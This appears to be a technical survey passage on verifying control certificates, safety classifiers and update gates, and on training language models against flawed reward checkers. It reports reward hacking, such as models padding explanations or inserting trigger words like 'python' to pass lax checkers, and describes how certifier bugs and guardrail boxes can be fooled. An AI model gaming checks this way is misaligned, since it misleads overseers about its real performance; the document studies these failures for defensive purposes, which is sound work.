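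In their experiment on a two-variable control problem, an existing method learned a V with several local minima, and some simulated trajectories did not converge to the origin. When they replaced the original network with PolarNet, the trajectories converged. They did not formally verify this result.

The single minimum also removes two earlier difficulties. The slope of V at the origin is exactly zero, so a solver no longer finds violations that come only from a misplaced minimum. Sublevel sets inside the domain form one connected piece around the target, which rules out the second interval in the example with moving levels. The decrease condition still has to be trained for and checked. In the unstable example with r = 0.05, V = x² has a single minimum, yet the system still passes a check that skips |x| < 0.1.

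The table compares what each method proves and leaves open.

| Method | What it proves | Largest system with a formal proof | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trajectories enter {V ≤ c₁} and stay | 4 variables, or 6 for a thin band | Motion inside {V ≤ c₁} |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | V is positive and falls in a box, outside a hole of 10⁻⁶ | 10 variables, or 4 with a neural controller | Motion inside the hole; trajectories that leave the box |
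| *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning* | Convergence to the origin | 2 variables | Systems that linearisation cannot settle |
| *Anchored Neural Networks* | Convergence to the origin | 2 variables | Systems without a stable homogeneous leading part |
| Zhong and colleagues | V has one minimum, at the origin | None | The decrease condition |

### The right input at the target

None of these designs for V makes the target an equilibrium. That depends on the controller. The structure that Li and colleagues use to enforce it is

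u(x) = c · tanh( N(x) − N(x*) + artanh(u*/c) ),

where x* is the target, u* the input that holds the system there and c the limit on the input. The formula requires u* to be smaller than c in absolute value.

Hu and colleagues use networks without constant terms, as the path-following code did. This is correct in their case because they assume the origin is an equilibrium under zero input. To use such a controller for the vehicle, an engineer would first have to redefine the input as its difference from l/r.

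Someone still has to calculate u* correctly. For the 12-variable drone, Li and colleagues give the hovering thrust of each of the four rotors as 0.486 × 9.81/4 = 1.190325, but the correct result is 1.191915. If their code uses the printed number, the modelled drone accelerates downwards at about 0.013 metres per second squared at its target, so the target is not an equilibrium. This may be only a misprint, and no formal proof depends on it because this drone passed only the simulation test. Evaluating f(x*) with the verifier's code would show whether the target is an equilibrium of the model. Even then, a real drone 1% heavier than the model would accelerate downwards at about 0.1 metres per second squared under the thrust that balances the model.

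## Safety classifiers: certified training, verified regions and update gates

A certificate comes with inequalities, and if they hold everywhere in a region, the safety claim follows. A safety classifier only predicts a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", for a state, a text or a change to a model. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout some region, but someone must also show that the region contains the inputs for which that label is correct. The equations of motion can show this for a machine, but nobody has a formula for harmful text, so people have to use examples instead.

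### Predicting whether a machine will become unsafe

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify the states of systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as an engine controller that changes mode. A state is positive if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within a fixed time, and negative otherwise. A simulator or the solver dReal supplies the training labels. The network classifies a state in about a millisecond, fast enough to monitor a running machine. On six test systems, the best networks labelled between 99.25% and 99.98% of the test states correctly.

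The dangerous error is a false negative, a positive state that the network labels negative. To remove these errors, Phan and colleagues use a form of counterexample-guided training. A genetic algorithm searches for states where the network's output is furthest from the true label, and the program retrains the network on the false negatives among them. They prove that, with high probability, this loop eventually removes every false negative. But the proof assumes that the search finds a false negative whenever one exists, which a genetic algorithm cannot guarantee.

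On three systems, the searches stopped finding false negatives after five to ten rounds. On a model of a car's powertrain, they still found about 70 per round over 150 rounds. The share of false negatives among all test states fell from 0.33% to 0.15%, while false alarms rose from 0.48% to 2.89%.

Phan and colleagues test accuracy on states that were not used in training. A sequential test keeps drawing states until it can accept or reject a claim such as "at most 0.2% of states are false negatives". Their main network passed this test on four systems after 2,300 to 2,900 states each. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 1% if the true rate is below 0.1% or above 0.3%.

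These rates are percentages of all states, not just the positive ones. Half of the test states were positive, so 0.2% of all states is 0.4% of the positive ones. If only 1% of states were positive, a network could miss a fifth of them and still meet the limit.

The score also depends on where the states come from. On the powertrain model, a network trained on 20,000 uniformly drawn states labelled 96.68% of such states correctly. When half of the training states and all of the test states came from simulated runs, the score rose to 100%. The higher score measures accuracy on states the engine normally visits, and is little evidence of accuracy on states a fault could push it into.

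Lowering the classification threshold can also remove false negatives. The network outputs a number, and a state normally counts as positive if that number is at least 0.5. On a model of a nerve cell, lowering the threshold to 0.06 eliminated every false negative on the test set and reduced accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. At a threshold of zero, every state counts as positive, so the classifier never misses a danger but is useless, like the barrier candidate that is −1 everywhere.

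### A certifier's answer as an extra class

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) build a guaranteed bound into the classifier itself. Their goal is robustness, which means that no change to the input of size ε or less alters the label. The network gives each class i a score yᵢ and predicts the class j with the highest score. Suppose Kᵢ bounds how much score i can change per unit of change in the input. Within a distance ε, the winning score can then fall by at most Kⱼε, and a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢε. The network therefore computes one more score,

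y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ),

and if this is the highest, it answers "not robust" instead of naming a class.

Suppose the scores are 3 and 1 and both bounds are 2. For ε = 0.4, the extra score is 1 + (2 + 2) × 0.4 = 2.6. This is below the first class's score of 3, which proves that its label is stable. For ε = 0.6, the extra score is 3.4, which is above 3, so the answer is "not robust".

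Training needs no separate verifier. "Not robust" is never the correct answer in the training data, so the ordinary classification loss penalises it. Gradient descent then widens the gap between the scores or lowers the bounds. This is certified training applied to a classifier instead of a control certificate. As Leino and colleagues point out, a network could meet their formal definition of global robustness by answering "not robust" to every input; only the loss discourages this.

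The proof shows that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network labels a harmful input "safe", the extra class may well prove that all nearby inputs get the same wrong label. Leino and colleagues therefore report the share of test inputs that the network labels both correctly and robustly, which was 63% for handwritten digits at ε = 1.58.

### Equal scores and a verified replacement

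The argument for the extra score is correct, but the released code did not follow it exactly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults. In the simplest, when the code looked for the strongest rival, it left out every class whose score equalled the winning score, instead of only the winning class j. If all scores were equal, no rival remained, the extra score was minus infinity, and the code certified the label for any ε, even though the smallest change can alter the label at a tie.

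In one example from Tobler and colleagues, a network multiplies its single input by 0.9 and outputs the result and its negative as scores. When the input is 0, both scores are 0. The extra score should be 1.8ε, which is higher than both, but the code computed minus infinity. An attacker who knows a network's weights can search for such inputs. Tobler and colleagues found some by gradient descent for image classifiers trained on three standard datasets.

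Another fault made the bounds themselves too low. To estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are tiny, this constant dominates. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of an ordinary digit classifier's second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the true bounds essentially unchanged. The code then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly and robustly labelled at ε = 1.58. But for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, a change of at most that size altered a label the code had certified. As with the fixed tolerance in the Lyapunov template, false claims passed because a constant ignored the network's scale. The third fault is rounding, which can turn the bounds for very small weights into zero.

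Even without these faults, the method approaches the true stretching factor from below, so its estimate can be too small. For example, a constructed layer that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other unchanged has a true factor of 3. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the method gives 2.24 and then 2.98, neither of which is a valid upper bound.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that it certifies only robust labels. The replacement computes upper bounds that approach the true factor. The square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M is never below the true factor, and here it is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16. Replacing M by MᵀM squares the true factor, so the square root of the new bound is also an upper bound on the original factor, √(√(81 + 1)) ≈ 3.01. Repeating this step brings the bound as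 close to 3 as needed. The program uses exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result.

On a digit classifier trained with Leino and colleagues' method, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3, and the original code certified 95.76%. On two other datasets the gap was at most 0.30 percentage points. Although training had lowered the bounds that the faulty code computed, these results show no sign that it had exploited the faults. The large failures came from deliberately constructed networks and inputs.

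Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for the largest network. Certifying each label then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. It also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas the running network rounds.

### Harmful text as a region of activations

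A guardrail classifier gives each prompt or reply a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold τ. Robustness as defined for images is hard to apply to text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore check only the classifier's last step, which takes the vector of activations x that the network has produced from the text and computes the score σ(w·x + b). Here σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function with σ(0) = 0.5. They run known harmful prompts through the network, draw a box around the resulting vectors, and check whether every point in the box scores above τ.

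The box gives each coordinate a range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The lowest score lies at the corner where every term of the sum is as small as possible:

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Because σ is increasing, the whole box passes exactly when σ(z_min) > τ. The check takes one pass over the coordinates and leaves no undecided cases. Kezins and colleagues first rotate the axes to match the data so that the box fits more tightly. They rotate w the same way, which leaves every score unchanged.

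As an example, let w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, and let the box be [0.2, 1] × [−1, 0.1]. The worst corner combines the lowest first coordinate with the highest second one, so

z_min = 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The score there is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the box passes. If the last bound rises from 0.1 to 0.6, z_min becomes 0.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.5. The score is then 0.38, and the box fails.

Suppose the larger box came from two harmful prompts, with activations (0.2, −1) and (1, 0.6). The classifier catches both, with scores of 0.94 and 0.57. The violation is at the corner (0.2, 0.6), which matches neither prompt and which perhaps no text can produce. A smaller box is easier to verify but covers less of the harm. Cutting this one back to 0.1 makes it pass but excludes the second prompt.

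Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful prompts came from a separate dataset of toxic statements. To measure how well the boxes capture harm, they built them from 9,900 harmful records and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless held-out records. For the final verification, they built the boxes from all 10,000 harmful records. They found a violation in every configuration, across all three classifiers, with one box or several, and at both thresholds they tried.

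For the single boxes, this result was certain in advance, because each box contains all 10,000 harmful records by construction and some of those records score far below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the violations are real. The classifiers do miss real harmful prompts, but scoring the records would have shown this without the box check. The researchers also split the records into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. Those failures were less certain in advance, because this kind of clustering can leave outliers out of every box.

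The table gives the results at the threshold that best balances missed harm against false alarms. The last column comes from a second method, explained below.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful evaluation records caught | Lowest score of a known harmful record | Predicted share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 0.070 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 0.002 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 0.003 | 80% |

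Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same records they used for evaluation, so the 100% for Llama-3.1-8B is not a held-out result. Its threshold equals the lowest score among the 100 harmful records. A new harmful record from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the lowest of 100 earlier ones, so we should expect about 100 misses in 10,000 such records.

A single box captured only 23% of the held-out harmful records for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model's representations of harm are spread over a wide area. The number of coordinates may explain much of the difference. In any one coordinate, a new record has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. The Llama model has 4,096 coordinates, so if they were independent,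 a new record would fall inside every range only 44% of the time. For the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the observed 83%. Llama's observed 23% is well below the calculated 44%, perhaps because the rotated axes fit the construction records better than new ones.

The second method replaces the box with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the harmful activations. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then z = w·x + b is Gaussian with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the probability of a score above τ follows from a standard formula. This probability is exact for the fitted distribution, but real prompts may not follow it. For BERT, the formula predicts that the classifier catches 55% of harmful prompts, but it caught 86 of the 100 in the evaluation set.

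Kezins and colleagues did not train a classifier against the box check. Because the network determines where the box is, such training could move the known harmful prompts into a tight cluster with high scores, and the box around them would then pass. New harmful prompts could still fall outside the box, and the check does not cover how the network turns text into activations. Counting how many held-out harmful prompts fall inside the box would reveal the problem.

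### Gates for systems that change themselves

A system that repeatedly changes its own parameters can use a gate to accept or reject each update. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that classifiers cannot serve as this gate indefinitely. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step n, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting improvements.

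The argument compares how often safe and unsafe updates produce the same features, meaning the numbers that the classifier reads. Suppose no combination of features is more than ten times as likely for safe updates as for unsafe ones. Then TPRₙ can be at most 10δₙ, and if the δₙ have a finite sum, so do the TPRₙ. When the ratio has no upper limit but large values are rare enough, Hölder's inequality gives a weaker bound,

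TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β below 1.

With β = 3/4 and δₙ = 1/n², the bound is C/n^1.5, which still has a finite sum. Scrivens proves the same for every schedule in which the risk falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1.

The proof no longer works if the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n). The sum of these risks is still finite, but Scrivens acknowledges that an optimal classifier may then meet both conditions. For Gaussian features it does, because TPRₙ shrinks slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. Scrivens therefore also bounds the sum of TPRₙ over a finite number of steps. If the features of safe and unsafe updates follow Gaussians one standard deviation apart, a gate that lets through 1% of unsafe updates accepts at most 9% of safe ones. For the same features, the sum of TPRₙ over a million steps with a total risk of 1 is at most 87, compared with 500,000 for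 a verifier that accepts half of all safe updates and no unsafe ones.

### The overlap assumption

All of this assumes overlap, meaning that wherever safe updates can occur in the feature space, unsafe ones can too. This is plausible for a classifier that reads a few summary statistics, but false for one that reads every parameter, since the parameters determine whether an update is safe. Scrivens replies that if safe and unsafe updates were perfectly separable, a perfect test would exist and no gate would be needed. But a perfect test may exist without anyone knowing how to compute it efficiently.

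The verifier that Scrivens proposes as an alternative also breaks the assumption. It starts from parameters θ₀ that full testing has shown to be safe with a margin m, such as the smallest distance between a robot's path and any obstacle. If L bounds how far the path can move per unit of change in the parameters, then every θ with

‖θ − θ₀‖ < r = m/L

is safe, because the path moves by less than m. The gate accepts exactly the updates in this ball. That rule is itself a function that reads the parameters and answers "accept" or "reject". The ball contains safe updates and no unsafe ones, so there is no overlap for any classifier that can read the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖. Such a classifier could use the same rule. The theorem limits gates whose inputs cannot separate safe updates from unsafe ones, whether those gates are learned or not.

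### Comparing the two kinds of gate

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier configurations on a network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The classifiers included linear models, random forests and deep networks, and all of them failed the two conditions. One gate accepted 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones, which is hardly better than chance. Another rejected everything after step 42. Fifteen others, each trained on 1,000 examples, let through between 49 and 89 unsafe updates each. One deep network let through 52 even though it had labelled every training example correctly.

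These classifiers performed poorly, but that is weak evidence for the theorem. A finite run cannot show that an infinite sum diverges, and any classifier with a constant error rate fails the first condition, however small the rate. Ten of the 15 configurations also used all 240 parameters as input, and the overlap assumption does not hold in that case. Their errors are more likely because 1,000 examples were too few to learn the boundary.

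The verifier accepted 500 of 500 updates, all of them safe, but those updates were about 30 times smaller than the random ones used to test the classifiers (a standard deviation of 0.00033 per parameter, compared with 0.01). Only about 19% of the larger updates were safe, while all the smaller ones fell inside the ball, so a gate that accepted everything would also have scored perfectly on them. When Scrivens gave the verifier updates of the larger size, it accepted none in 200 steps. A typical update of that size is 0.155 long, and the ball's radius is 0.0073.

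The 500 small updates also cannot have accumulated. That many random steps would move the parameters about 0.11 from the centre, more than 15 times the radius, so each update must have been a new variation on the same controller. The sum of the TPRₙ can therefore grow forever without the controller improving.

The gate has to move the ball to make substantial progress. Scrivens picks the best controller found in one ball, tests it fully, and draws a new ball around it. Repeating this for ten balls improved the robot's score by about 10%. On a simulated arm with obstacles, however, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten balls, so progress almost stopped. Each move also requires the resource-intensive test that the gate is meant to avoid.

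### What the ball leaves out

The ball's proof covers only the situations used to measure the margin, which for the simulated robot are 100 fixed pairs of start and target. A controller inside the ball could still hit an obstacle from a start between two tested ones. Scrivens states this restriction and compares it with a classifier's dependence on its training distribution. Still, a finite list of situations is a much weaker basis than the whole regions that verifiers check for Lyapunov functions.

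The proof also needs a valid L. In the run with 500 updates, L was estimated as 2.5 times the largest value seen in 300 random trials. Analytical constants for a controller of the same size came to 112 and 3,227, which would shrink the radius from 0.0073 to about 0.003 or 0.0001. Scrivens reports that, with analytical constants, every sampled controller inside the ball was safe, for networks of up to 17,408 parameters. With estimated constants, the guarantee can fail. In one of five runs on the arm with obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks, so the margin, L or both must have been wrong.

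Scrivens also applied the method while fine-tuning 1.26 million parameters added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. A model counted as safe if it passed a test with ten adversarial prompts. Of 200 updates, 158 fell inside the ball and were accepted without a test, and the other 42 all passed the test. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, 151 updates fell inside the ball, and 20 of the other 49 failed the test. The final model scored 0.98 and counted as unsafe. Scrivens presents the experiment as evidence that the mechanism works at this scale, not that the test is adequate.

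The first of these runs used the test score itself, 1.0, as the margin m. If that score is the share of prompts the model handles safely, it jumps whenever an answer changes from safe to unsafe. No constant L can bound the rate of change at a jump, so r = m/L would not give a valid radius for any estimate of L.

Where the constants are valid, the ball's proof holds for every update inside it, including updates that an optimiser chose because they pass, whereas a measured error rate applies only to updates drawn in the same way as the test data. If a gate has only a measured error rate, every new attempt is another chance for an unsafe update to pass, as with repeated searches during training, and an optimiser that learns from each rejection could find one sooner. Scrivens did not test updates chosen to fool the gate.

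## Training against flawed checkers and scoring on held-out cases

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which learns from rejected answers as well as accepted ones. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the program a verifier, although it only checks individual answers and proves nothing about the model's other answers. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the measured score can rise while true performance falls. Developers usually don't notice, because scoring every answer correctly would require a perfect checker, which nobody has.

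### A task with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies authorization policies, which allow or block actions that an AI agent requests, such as sending an email. A policy reads ten features of the request, including the tool, the user's role and the login level, and applies the first rule that matches. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can tabulate every decision.

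The model receives the policy, a request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A fixed program lists the features that the explanation cites, and an exact oracle computes which features mattered. A set of features is a sufficient reason if their values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Suppose a policy's only rule blocks users without a login from sending data to public websites. For a request blocked by this rule, the login level and the destination together form the only minimal sufficient reason.

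Let E be the set of cited features and U the union of all minimal sufficient reasons for the decision. Precision, P = |E ∩ U| / |E|, is the share of cited features that matter. Recall, Q, is the largest value of |E ∩ m| / |m| over the minimal reasons m, so it is 1 if the explanation covers any one of them completely. The true score is

2PQ / (P + Q),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. It measures faithfulness to the policy's reasons, not to the model's own reasoning.

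Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened this checker in seven ways:

- Outcome-only rewards the right decision word and ignores the reasons.
- Sufficiency measures how far the cited features fix the decision.
- Recall-only uses Q without P.
- Extraction noise randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- Coarse taxonomy cannot distinguish features within a group.
- Stale policy works from a policy with one rule missing.
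- LLM judge uses a language model to decide which features the text cites.

One explanation from the end of training against the sufficiency checker shows how padding works. It justifies blocking an intern's email by citing eight features, of which only three matter, so P = 3/8 = 0.375. The three cover a whole minimal reason, so Q = 1 and the true score is 0.75/1.375 ≈ 0.55. The sufficiency checker gave the explanation 1.00 because the eight features do determine the decision, and it would have given the same score to an explanation that cited only the three. Citing extra features therefore never lowers the checker's score, and can raise it when the model does not reliably pick out the features that matter.

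### What training did to the true score

The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 held-out requests, which came from four policies not used in training. After 150 steps of training on the exact score, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. In the first run against the sufficiency checker, the measured score on the same requests reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. That fall is about 2.4 standard errors if the two true scores are independent. A second run against the checker ended with a true score of 0.639. The first run's true score ended 0.204 below the exact-training average; 0.140 of that gap is improvement the run failed to make, and the other 0.064 is decline from the starting score.

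The outcome-only checker failed differently, by giving identical scores to whole groups of answers to the same prompt. Nearly every answer contained the right decision word, which was enough to pass. The training method reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The true score ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

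Three of the flawed checkers did little or no harm. A stale policy gives many explanations the wrong score but rarely changes which of two explanations scores higher, and the training method depends mostly on that ranking. The coarse taxonomy and the LLM judge also mostly preserved the ranking.

### Predicting the damage before training

Testing whether a checker ranks two texts correctly doesn't require training any model. Arunkumar and colleagues generated explanations for 60 requests, with known citations that ranged from faithful to padded to irrelevant. A checker's selection error is how often it prefers the worse of two such texts, counting ties as half. Its gap is the average score it gives minus the average true score, so a checker is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. In the table, a slash separates values from two runs.

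| Checker used in training | Selection error | Gap | True score after training | Steps that taught nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838 / 0.905 | 11 / 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 / 0.639 | 68 / 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678 / 0.648 | 0 |
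| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844 / 0.806 | 9 / 12 |
| Stale policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 / 0.840 | 16 / 4 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these runs. The loss compared with exact training is roughly β·s·u, where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that taught the model something. They found β = 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and they recommend a pessimistic checker when one has to choose.

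The table supports that advice less clearly than the formula does. Recall-only and 15% noise have almost the same selection error, and the noise did slightly more damage (0.193 and 0.223, compared with 0.179). The optimistic checker looks worse only after dividing by u, because half of its steps taught the model nothing. The better reason to prefer a pessimistic checker is that it doesn't hide the damage. Under 15% noise, the measured score was about 0.16 below the true one, so nobody would have accepted the model based on that score, whereas the sufficiency checker made a damaged model look nearly perfect.

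The kind of error a checker makes matters more than how common it is. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and performance levelled off below what they could have reached. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with an arbitrary result, and true performance fell almost to zero. Checkers that consistently rejected some correct answers mostly delayed learning. Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate before training did not predict the outcome, because training changes how often the model triggers the error.

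Selection error was the better predictor, but it depends on the test texts. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations, which expose the sufficiency checker's flaw. Without them, that checker's selection error would have been lower. Their audit also needs the exact score, which is missing in most tasks where the checker is in doubt.

### What replicated

The formula was fitted after the first set of runs, so testing it fairly requires later runs. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program and tried two model families, several numerical settings and a second random seed. Training against the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The model padded its explanations every time. The stale policy and the coarse taxonomy again did little harm.

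The size of the loss did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first replication run, but the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained weights and their numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. A better starting model did turn one negligible loss into a clear one, which suggests a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the checker.

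In the replication, optimistic checkers looked worse without any adjustment. Scores fell by 0.122 with the recall-only checker and by 0.018 with 15% noise. The ratio between the two values of β was 3.2, but its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how much scores would fall for a larger model.

### Auditing checkers without an exact score

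Where no exact score exists, a stricter checker can be used instead. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, gives deliberately altered answers to a lax checker and a strict one, then examines the answers that only the lax one accepts. In a test with 100 wrong programs, the lax checker accepted 55. It accepted 26 after it stopped treating printed text as a correct result, and none after Ray added hidden tests. Ray planted these bugs, so the rates are weak evidence about checkers in ordinary use. The final result of zero applies only to those 100 programs, and the strict checker may have gaps too.

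A low acceptance rate can mislead too. One existing validator rejected all 80 faulty tool calls in Ray's test, but only because it could not parse any of them. An audit should therefore include correct answers and count parsing failures separately.

Evidence from real training data suggests that such gaps are common in code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempted repairs from a dataset used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct repair on a case described in the bug report.

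### New cases and independent scorers

A held-out set can supply new cases, an independent scorer or both. New cases show whether a model has memorised its training cases, but they don't reveal a checker's flaw if the same checker scores them. On the same 96 new requests, the same model scored 0.940 under the sufficiency checker and 0.667 under exact scoring.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker compared only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to new test prompts, but 2.2% were correct.

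Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect such errors. Two tasks can have the same prompts and checker even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same answers, scores and gradients. Any alarm computed from that record must therefore go off equally often in both. Scoring more prompts with the same checker doesn't help. A person who reads the answers may still notice the errors by using knowledge of the task that is not in the record.

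An independent scorer adds such knowledge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the majority vote of a panel of models to compare two training checkers for medical and scientific answers. The weaker checker agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. The model trained against the weaker checker peaked at step 200, while the other kept improving to the end of training. This comparison cannot reveal errors that the panel shares with a checker. For controllers, simulated trajectories provide an independent test because they do not use the certificate.

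A total score can hide a fault even when the scorer is exact. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real authorization policies that were not used in training. The padding model had the highest total score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, although the difference was within the uncertainty. It cited nearly every feature, so its recall was 0.965 but its precision was only 0.702. On these policies the gain in recall outweighed the loss in precision, so the padding shows only when recall and precision are reported separately.

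### Returning failures to training

If an independent scorer finds errors, developers can add the cases that revealed them to the training data. Those cases are then no longer held out, so developers need new ones to measure the retrained model. Phan and colleagues did this with their state classifier, retraining it on false negatives and measuring its accuracy on separate states.

Moya and colleagues did something similar with their language model. They revealed the true labels of a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each training step to make the wrong answers in that quarter less likely. On new test prompts, 95.2% of the answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they labelled every accepted answer. The labels were perfect, and the one planted shortcut appeared in every prompt. Real errors are more varied, so a random quarter may contain few or no examples of a rare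 error.

For a safety classifier, the source of the new test cases matters as much as their number. If developers add a missed harmful prompt to the training data and test on rewordings of it, they learn whether the classifier now catches that kind of prompt. To find other kinds it misses, they need a different search, or prompts from people who did not know which failures went into training.

### How selection uses up a held-out check

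A held-out score is a fair estimate only if the candidate doesn't depend on the held-out cases. Suppose 20 safety classifiers each miss 5% of harmful texts, and their errors are independent. On a held-out set of 100 harmful texts, there is a 92% chance that at least one classifier misses two or fewer. A developer who picks the classifier with the best score will usually report a miss rate of 2% or less, although its true rate is 5%.

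The problem gets worse when earlier scores guide the design of later candidates. In one experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could see how well each method worked on six models, but the researchers withheld a seventh. As the agent tried 34 methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On the seventh it rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the improvement did not carry over to a new model.

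In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of false progress: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and designing candidates in response to earlier results. Standard statistical corrections address the first two by accounting for the number of tests. To address the third, Sun and colleagues tell the search only whether each candidate was accepted, not its score. Later candidates can then depend on the test cases only through the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite.

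With K candidates per round and p acceptances before round t, there are C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ possible lists, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. The method divides its allowed error probability α among all of them:

δ = α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹ ].

For α = 0.05 and K = 8, a candidate in the first round gets an error budget of 0.0016. In round 100, after three acceptances, the budget is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that point, even a candidate that does no worse than the current system on any test case must do better on more than 50 of them to be accepted.

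Sun and colleagues tested the method on programs that classify forest types. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by existing selection methods brought no real improvement, compared with 0% for their method. The practical benefit was small, because taking the best candidate in each round gave almost the same final improvement, 7.04 percentage points compared with 7.02. The guarantee also covers only the score in use, so if a flawed checker computes that score, the method certifies real improvements in the wrong quantity.

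Reuse is often less harmful than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let AI agents develop models on eight datasets while repeatedly consulting the same validation scores, and saw no overfitting. The agents did about as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best. With this one-bit feedback, if N feedback histories are possible and the set has n cases, the measured error rate is within

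√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of the true rate, except with probability δ. For up to 50 queries and seven improvements, N is about 14 million. With 5,000 cases and δ = 0.05/7, the formula gives 4.7 percentage points, but with 100 cases it gives 33. The size of the validation set may also explain why the search in *cua-speedrun* failed so badly, since it had only six models to learn from.

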